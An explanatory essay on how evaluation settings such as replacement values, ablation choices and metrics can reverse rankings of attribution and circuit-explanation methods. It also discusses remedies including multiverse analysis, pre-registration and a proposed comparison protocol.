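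The refined version of AHA leads on both metrics it was trained on, but TIS, which removes subsets of image patches, leads on the other two. AHA's advantage carries over only partly to a second transformer, where it again has the smallest drop in confidence but ranks third on how often confidence rises. Neither of these measures is a neutral check. For example, a heatmap with values close to 1 almost everywhere would leave the image nearly intact and score very well on the drop in confidence.

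Optimising for a metric doesn't guarantee the best score on it. MDA searches for the best deletion and insertion scores for each image, which takes over 13 seconds per image, but it does worse than TIS on both.

This does not make AHA a bad method. Hsia and colleagues say that trying to score well on a benchmark within its rules is not mere gaming, since benchmarks are meant to inspire such attempts. But deletion and insertion can no longer provide independent evidence that AHA is faithful. *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that both are proxies for explanation quality and are sensitive to the replacement. It reports that AHA also does well on ROAD and on a test of whether heatmaps match the outlines of objects, though an object's outline may not show what the classifier used.

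### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis varies the same choices that a search does, but reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed it for psychology in 2016. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and reports how the conclusions vary.

In 2020, the three psychologists who named researcher degrees of freedom described the specification curve, a plot of the results from every specification. The upper part shows the results sorted from lowest to highest, and the lower part marks which options each specification used. If all the results at one end use blur, for example, the marks for blur cluster there, and the reader can see which choice matters.

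*MIRTO* (2026) applies the idea to methods that find abnormalities in brain scans. These are not explanation methods, but comparing them involves the same kind of choices. The study ranks four methods under 15,552 defensible settings and reports how often each pair of methods appears in its less common order.

| Pair | Settings with the less common order | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| REFLECT and UCCD | 47.2% | 38.9–49.9% |
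| UCCD and cDDPM | 39.3% | 25.0–49.3% |
| REFLECT and AnomalyDINO | 1.0% | 0.9–1.4% |
| UCCD and AnomalyDINO | 0.9% | 0.8–1.1% |

By choosing suitable settings, a researcher could rank either REFLECT or UCCD above the other. But the order of AnomalyDINO and either of those methods is the same in about 99% of settings. Calling the ranking "unstable" would hide this difference, so results for each pair are more useful than a count of distinct rankings.

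The percentages depend on which options the researcher includes, so they are not probabilities that one method is better. In the experiments by Wickstrøm and colleagues, two of the three replacements are kinds of noise and the third is blur. If Saliency scored better with both kinds of noise and LRP scored better with blur, Saliency would win two thirds of the settings. Adding two more kinds of blur with the same result would give LRP three fifths, without any new information about the explanations.

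### Small changes in tests of circuits

The largest multiverse analysis of explanations so far concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of a neural network, usually a set of components and their connections, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they usually disable the rest of the network and check whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour. Disabling a component, called ablation, requires a replacement value, just as removing a pixel does.

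Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the details of a faithfulness metric matter. Their main example is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John", and the test measures how much of that preference, in logits, the circuit preserves. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it preserved 87%.

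Miller and colleagues varied three parts of the test:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average over many sentences, lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for components but not for connections.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, lowered the score.

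Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. The combination that best matched the circuit's description had a median score well over 100%.

Even the order of averaging can change the score. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

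They also show that the choice of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. They study a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every text. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out.

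An earlier study judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the first answer and found that none fully recovered the circuit, but the algorithms used the second kind of ablation. When Miller and colleagues judged versions of the same algorithms against the second answer, all three recovered it perfectly. The evaluator first has to decide what the explanation should include, as with the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

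### Nearly 16,000 ways to find one circuit

Miller and colleagues show that scores change, but not how often two reasonable analysts would reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for the same sentence-completion task on the smallest version of GPT-2. Mahale's motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst with the same tool would write an incompatible one.

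Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every option from published software. The plan crossed these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method, with the type of altered sentence where one is needed | 22 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

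That makes 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers of the network dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements appeared. Two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, where the highest possible rate with nine statements is 88.9%.

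The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale calls these contradictory, but they may be compatible, because the first describes a large circuit and the second a small one. A network's few strongest connections could lie in its late layers while most of its weaker ones lie in the early layers. But a reader who saw only one statement would get a very different impression from a reader who saw only the other.

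The next table shows how often pairs disagree when they share one of the choices, or when their circuits have the same size.

| Held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

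Fixing the metric increases agreement more than fixing any other single choice, but most pairs still disagree. Circuit size matters much more, although analysts don't choose it directly. It results from the threshold and the other choices.

The flip rate also depends on how detailed the statement is. A version with only two possible statements, written for a person affected by a decision, changed in 39.5% of pairs, where the maximum is 50%. A version with 12 possible statements changed in 76.8% of pairs. Under alternative definitions of "sparse" and "distributed", the main figure stayed between 70% and 77%.

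The circuits differed as much as the statements did. The median pair shared 4% of the connections that either contained. Different circuits could still do the same job, so Mahale checked whether they gave correct answers to the same sentences. They agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would produce. The specifications therefore did not produce interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

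### Discarded results and a misleading comparison

The threshold discarded results very unevenly across the four metrics:

| Metric | Specifications kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

The design gave each metric a quarter of the specifications, but comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of those that survived. The imbalance has a larger effect on the 59.4% figure because that figure comes from pairs of specifications that share a metric, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of specifications. About 77% of those pairs use comprehensiveness. The figure therefore mainly describes disagreement within comprehensiveness, and could be quite different if all four metrics counted equally. Mahale discloses the discard rates but does not reweight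 the results.

Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Taken together, the random circuits looked more stable, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing against 73.2% for the real ones. Among pairs of the same size, the result reversed, with 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for real ones. The breakdown by size shows why:

| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Real circuits: pairs that disagree | Random circuits: pairs that disagree |
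|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the network, so it always leads to the same statement. This stability made the random circuits look better overall, even though it is unrelated to finding the right mechanism. Comparing circuits of the same size mostly removes the problem, and Mahale reasonably concludes that the real circuits carry some information.

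The 27.5% figure also averages over circuit sizes with very different rates of disagreement. Circuits with 10 connections account for about half of the same-size pairs, and those with 10,000 for over a third. Between 34% and 58% of the real pairs disagree in these broad statements at every size up to 2,000 connections, but none do at 5,000 and above.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a smaller version on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The confidence intervals, such as 72.5% to 73.8% for the main result, reflect only the uncertainty within this set of specifications, not how the result would vary with other models. The percentages also do not apply directly to attributions for images or text, which involve different choices and are usually compared by score rather than through a written statement.

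### Whether published results were steered

These experiments show that someone could choose settings, models or training objectives to get a desired result, but not that anyone did so in a published comparison. Wickstrøm and colleagues, Hsia and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all produced their favourable results deliberately and said so.

There is good evidence that published practice varies. Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of circuits and related methods, and no two tested their results in the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 sources, found more than 400 metrics for explanations, many of which differed only in their settings or data. This variation gives researchers room to choose, but it would also arise if every team picked a sensible test before seeing any results.

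Many researchers also have an incentive to search for favorable choices, because they evaluate methods they invented. Some papers disclose tuning that could help their own method, as *Restricting the Flow* does. Such tuning makes a comparison less even, but readers can take it into account, unlike an unreported search.

Steering can also happen without bad intentions. Sharma and colleagues note that inexperience or lack of time can lead analysts to a misleading explanation. Circuit researchers often test many candidates and refine the promising ones, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that a single estimate can mislead in this situation. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high even if the researcher reports it honestly.

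The 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit looks convincing, but several of the alternatives that Miller and colleagues tried would have raised doubts. It is hard to tell from this one case whether the original researchers tried several tests and kept the best or ran only one that happened to give a plausible result, because a reader would see the same thing either way.

Comparing many papers could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could rerun the comparisons from 20 papers that introduce an attribution method, using the same 18 defensible settings for each, and check where the published setting ranks by how much it favours the new method. If the choice of setting had nothing to do with the results, the published setting would be the most favourable in about one of the 20 papers. If it were the most favourable in ten, that would be strong evidence that the choice and the results were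 connected.

Even that would not prove that a team had searched for a favourable setting. The team might have designed its method around a particular replacement value for good reasons and then used the same value in the test, which would also place the published setting near the favourable end. Dated analysis plans or records of abandoned settings would help distinguish this from a search. None of the studies described here has run such a comparison, so how often researchers have steered published rankings of explanation methods, knowingly or not, remains unmeasured.

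## Ways to limit or justify the choices

Researchers can guard against rankings steered by the choice of settings without knowing how common they are. They can average over many settings, test the metrics, publish or fix their settings in advance, or work out which settings suit the explanation's purpose. Each approach narrows the choices but leaves some open.

### Averaging ranks over settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting on a list and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank:

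$$\mathrm{MRR}_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the list of settings, $M$ is the number of methods, and $R_m(a)$ is method $m$'s rank under setting $a$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest. The paper uses it with the deletion curve, so lower is better. It describes 1 as the worst value, but with three methods the worst possible value is 0.67.

The table shows the results for their 18 settings, with the standard deviation across settings after each average.

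| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 ± 0.33 | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.27 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.31 | 0.37 ± 0.31 | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

One place in the ranking equals 0.33, so LRP leads KernelSHAP by less than a tenth of a place overall, and Saliency by about a third of a place. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a method's rank typically moves by almost a full place from one setting to another.

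Some of LRP's figures must be wrong. Without ties, each column should add up to 1, but PneumoniaMNIST's adds up to 0.91, which suggests that LRP's score there should be about 0.30. A method with no spread has the same rank in every setting, so its average has to be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, not 0.21 or 0.26. On FashionMNIST, 0.33 with no spread would mean that LRP always came second, yet it came last in the paper's starting setting. LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is too small to rely on.

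The average also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B in three of five settings. If the evaluator ranks only these two, A averages 0.20 and B averages 0.30, so A wins (lower is better). The evaluator then adds method C, which comes last in those three settings and between B and A in the other two. A's average becomes 0.27 and B's becomes 0.20, so B wins, although neither method's scores in the individual settings have changed.

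The result also depends on which settings are listed, as the choice between kinds of noise and blur showed. Ranking also discards the size of each difference, so a method that wins ten settings by 0.001 and loses eight by 0.2 comes out ahead. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier, and they propose a public database of benchmark results. If the database stored the score for every setting, readers could apply their own list instead of relying on the published average.

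### Testing whether a metric is consistent

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* introduces MetaQuantus, which tests metrics without needing the correct explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Add noise to the images or to the model's weights, either so little that the predictions stay the same or so much that they change.
2. Compute the explanations and their scores again.
3. After a small change, check whether the scores and the ranking of explanation methods stay the same. After a large change, check whether the scores shift and get worse.
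4. Average the four results, where 1 is best.

The paper also ran two dummy metrics that ignore the model. One always returns the same scores, and the other returns random ones. The table shows results for noise added to the images. The results for the two real metrics come from ImageNet.

| Metric | Small change: scores stay similar | Small change: ranks stay the same | Large change: scores shift | Large change: scores get worse | Average |
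|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Dummy with constant scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Dummy with random scores | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness correlation has a lower average score than a dummy metric that returns the same numbers whatever the model does, so the separate scores that make up the average are more informative. The ImageNet test compared three explanation methods, so a random ranking would keep a method in the same place a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.34, no better than chance. But these rankings are for individual images, and an average over many images could be much steadier.

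The first column reports the average *p*-value from a test of whether the scores shifted. If small changes move scores up and down with no overall direction, *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Both real metrics average about 0.5, as a sound metric would, so these results are better than they look.

The last column assumes that explanations become less faithful when the model's weights are scrambled, which is doubtful. In a linear model, Gradient × Input gives the best order for replacing features with zero, whatever the weights. A metric that reflects this should not give the method a worse score after the weights change.

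MetaQuantus can also compare settings. The paper tests faithfulness correlation with three replacement values and four subset sizes. Mean colour with subsets of 102 pixels scored highest, but scores differed little across the 12 settings. This is compatible with the rank reversals in other studies, because two settings can each give consistent results and still rank two explanation methods in opposite orders. The paper warns that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid, and it tested only image classifiers.

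### Random explanations and known answers

A random explanation is a simple control. If established attribution methods do no better than a random order under some setting, as happened with black patches on the breast MRI scans, that setting is a poor way to compare them. But metrics that pass this check can still disagree about two non-random explanations, as Chan and colleagues' results showed.

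A stronger test uses a model whose correct explanation is known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of simple shapes. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time, so they could list every pixel that led to a prediction. They scored these explanations with four metrics, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, on 2,000 further images from each of two datasets. Even the best metric was 30% away from the value they expected for a perfect explanation. They therefore concluded, as quoted earlier, that such metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

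That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The path through the tree shows which pixels it checked, but not how much each one mattered. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculated the weights from impurity, which measures how mixed the training examples are at each step. These weights can differ from a pixel's effect on one prediction. Suppose a tree checks pixel A and then, if A is on, pixel B. It outputs 0 if A is on and B is off, and 10 otherwise. With both pixels on, switching A off changes nothing, yet A is on the path and gets a positive weight. A removal metric should therefore give this explanation a lower score, even though the experiment would count it as perfect.

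Deciding what score to expect from a correct explanation is also a problem. The work on normalised AOPC showed that an exactly correct explanation can score below 1, so such a score does not prove the metric wrong.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the effects directly. They extend an earlier benchmark, FunnyBirds, which uses computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. The evaluator can draw the same bird without its wings, which avoids having to fill a hole in the picture. The true importance of part $j$ is then the drop in the model's score:

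$$g_j=f(x)-f(x^{\setminus S_j})$$

This approach has been applied to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The answer describes what the model uses, even if the model has learned the wrong thing, whereas many earlier benchmarks describe only how the data were generated.

The formula still reflects a choice to remove one part at a time. If a classifier recognises a bird by either its beak or its wings, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both get a true importance of zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, and the benchmark would count that as wrong. The benchmark can reduce the problem of unnatural inputs, but its definition of importance determines how interactions are treated.

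Other benchmarks build the correct explanation into the data, on the assumption that the model learns it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and treats the shape as the correct explanation. This is reasonable because the background shouldn't help, but a network could tell a square from a circle by a single corner. An attribution that marks only that corner would then be faithful but score poorly. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that correct explanations derived from artificial data are trustworthy only with models built by hand, because ordinary training produces imperfect models that may work differently than intended.

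Results from handmade models, too, may not carry over to other models. A small model with known rules may respond sensibly to a blank patch when a large image classifier does not, so a metric that works on the small model could fail on the classifier. A compromise is to plant a shortcut in ordinary training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this approach for text. The approach uses a real trained model, but the evaluator knows only one part of the correct explanation.

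### Reporting and fixing settings in advance

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also proposes a ten-item reporting checklist, published in July 2026. Under this checklist, authors should state details such as the model output they explain, any normalisation, and the reference value the attribution method uses. They should also report at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric.

The checklist covers the attribution in much more detail than the metric. One of its examples of good reporting gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the step size or the number of images. The example mentions a blurred reference for Integrated Gradients but leaves out whether the insertion test started from the same blurred image. The paper notes elsewhere that insertion depends strongly on the starting image.

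A complete description can be short, as in this example: "We measured deletion by removing 224 pixels per step, most important first, until none remained. We replaced removed pixels with the training data's mean colour. The score is the average probability of the originally predicted class over all steps. We used 1,000 ImageNet validation images."

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes the interventions and tolerance in its definition of faithfulness. It concludes that gradient methods don't meet that definition, because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of the larger changes people have in mind.

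Disclosing the reported setting doesn't reveal how many others the researchers tried. Reporting results for several replacement values by default would partly solve this problem. With 1,000 images, 224 steps and two attribution methods, testing three values takes about 1.3 million model runs, or 22 minutes on hardware that processes 1,000 images per second. Readers could then see whether the methods' ranking stays the same across the three values, though researchers would still choose those values.

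Pre-registration means publishing a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. Mahale pre-registered the settings for the circuit study, but most pairs of statements still disagreed. Pre-registration limits selective reporting, but it can't stop a result from depending on the settings.

Pre-registration is easier to evade here than in a clinical trial, where the patients' results don't exist yet when the plan is registered. Someone comparing explanation methods can download the model, run the test privately in an afternoon and then register the winning settings. A plan is more convincing if another group chooses the test images afterwards, or if it specifies a model that has not been released. None of the studies described here tests whether pre-registration changes which explanation methods score best.

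### Whether a common standard removes bias

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue for standard metrics and for benchmarks tailored to fields such as healthcare and finance. They say standardisation would reduce the bias from letting users choose what they prefer, but their position paper doesn't test this claim.

A fixed standard would stop authors from picking whichever setting favours their method, but it would not correct a bias in the standard itself. ROAR, for example, favours attribution methods that mark solid blocks. If everyone used it, results would agree more across papers but would all favour those methods, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

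Suppose each setting introduces an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ research teams choose their settings independently and without looking at the results, the error in the average of their results falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If they all use the same setting, the error stays at $\sigma$ regardless of the number of teams. A standard setting is therefore most useful when teams would otherwise choose according to their results, and can be harmful when their choices would have varied for reasons unrelated to the results.

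Developers can also optimize their methods for a shared standard, as they did with the heatmap network trained on deletion and insertion. Requiring a small set of deliberately different settings would reduce both problems and make shared defaults more visible. The MetaQuantus experiments and the decision-tree study both used the Quantus software library, and the reporting checklist recommends it, so Quantus's default settings could become a standard without anyone having argued for them.

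### Choosing settings for credit-denial notices

A specific use can justify some settings and rule out others. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the regulation on these notices requires the reasons given to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use a particular method to select the reasons.

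Their example is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default among the factors, then lists those with the largest shares. In the terms used here, the reference profile supplies the replacement values.

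Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should represent someone who only just qualified. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should help applicants see where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows this choice, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with each feature at a favourable 75th percentile.

The difference can change the stated reason. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit an applicant uses and fall by 0.5 for each year of credit history. One applicant uses 90% of their credit and has two years of history.

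| Reference profile | Effect of credit use | Effect of short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 50% used, 4 years | 2.0 | 1.0 | Credit use |
| Strong applicant: 30% used, 12 years | 3.0 | 5.0 | Short history |

The law alone doesn't settle this choice, because the official interpretation accepts either of two comparisons, with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues rely on the first, but a lender could defend the second. The purpose of the notice is the stronger argument for using a profile near the approval line, but several profiles may be equally close to it.

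Neither the law nor the purpose settles how to treat interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
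| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If a notice gave two reasons based on the Shapley shares, it would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would help the applicant more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't clearly better. The notice would then list short history and high credit use, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors in the Shapley notice. The most useful pair to correct is late payments plus either of the interacting factors, which lowers the log-odds by 7. Selecting by comprehensiveness would give this pair. Individual corrections also fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting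 only one leaves the penalty in place and both appear to have no effect.

The three rules suit readers with different purposes: dividing responsibility for the score, finding a single error, or fixing two problems. The regulation doesn't give any of these purposes priority. Lenders could choose a purpose after seeing which reasons it leads to, so they should state the purpose first.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

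An evaluator comparing attribution methods X and Y can combine these remedies:

1. **State the claim.** For example: "The classifier depends more on the pixels that X ranks highest than on those that Y ranks highest." This calls for a deletion test.
2. **Sort the choices.** Fix those that the purpose settles, and list every defensible option for the rest. Treat close variants, such as two kinds of noise, as one option, and note where a replacement value matches a method's own reference.
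3. **Set a margin.** Decide the smallest difference that would matter in practice, such as 0.01 on the deletion score.
4. **Screen the settings.** On a separate set of images, drop any setting in which neither method beats a random order. This rule treats X and Y equally.
5. **Publish the plan.** Include the model, the number of test images and both methods' settings, and give it a date.
6. **Compare image by image.** For each remaining setting, subtract X's deletion score from Y's on every test image, and compute the average difference with a 95% confidence interval. Positive values favour X.

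The invented results below show what to report with three replacement values and a margin of 0.01.

| Case | Images | Mean colour | Blur | Inpainting | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.045 [0.036, 0.054] | 0.031 [0.022, 0.040] | 0.024 [0.015, 0.033] | X wins |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.045 [0.036, 0.054] | −0.028 [−0.037, −0.019] | 0.004 [−0.005, 0.013] | No winner: the ranking reverses |
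| 3 | 4,000 | 0.002 [−0.003, 0.007] | −0.001 [−0.006, 0.004] | 0.003 [−0.002, 0.008] | No winner: practical tie |
| 4 | 300 | 0.045 [0.028, 0.062] | 0.020 [0.003, 0.037] | 0.012 [−0.005, 0.029] | No winner: too little data |

X wins only if the whole interval is above 0.01 in every setting. The ranking reverses if one interval is entirely above 0.01 and another entirely below −0.01. The methods are practically tied if every interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Any other result is inconclusive.

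Testing more settings makes a false reversal more likely, so a reversal should also hold with wider intervals, such as 99%. It doesn't make a false win more likely, because the winner has to pass in every setting. In case 4, the evaluator can collect more data, but should decide how many images to add before adding any. Adding images until X wins would repeat the mistake that raised the false-positive rate in the psychology simulations.

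If a method must win in every setting, one unreasonable setting could block a deserved win, so the evaluator should give a reason for including each setting on the list. In case 2, if the intended use clearly calls for the mean colour, the evaluator can report that X wins for that use and that the result reverses with blur. The evaluator must have made that choice in the plan, because by this stage they know which replacement value favours which method.
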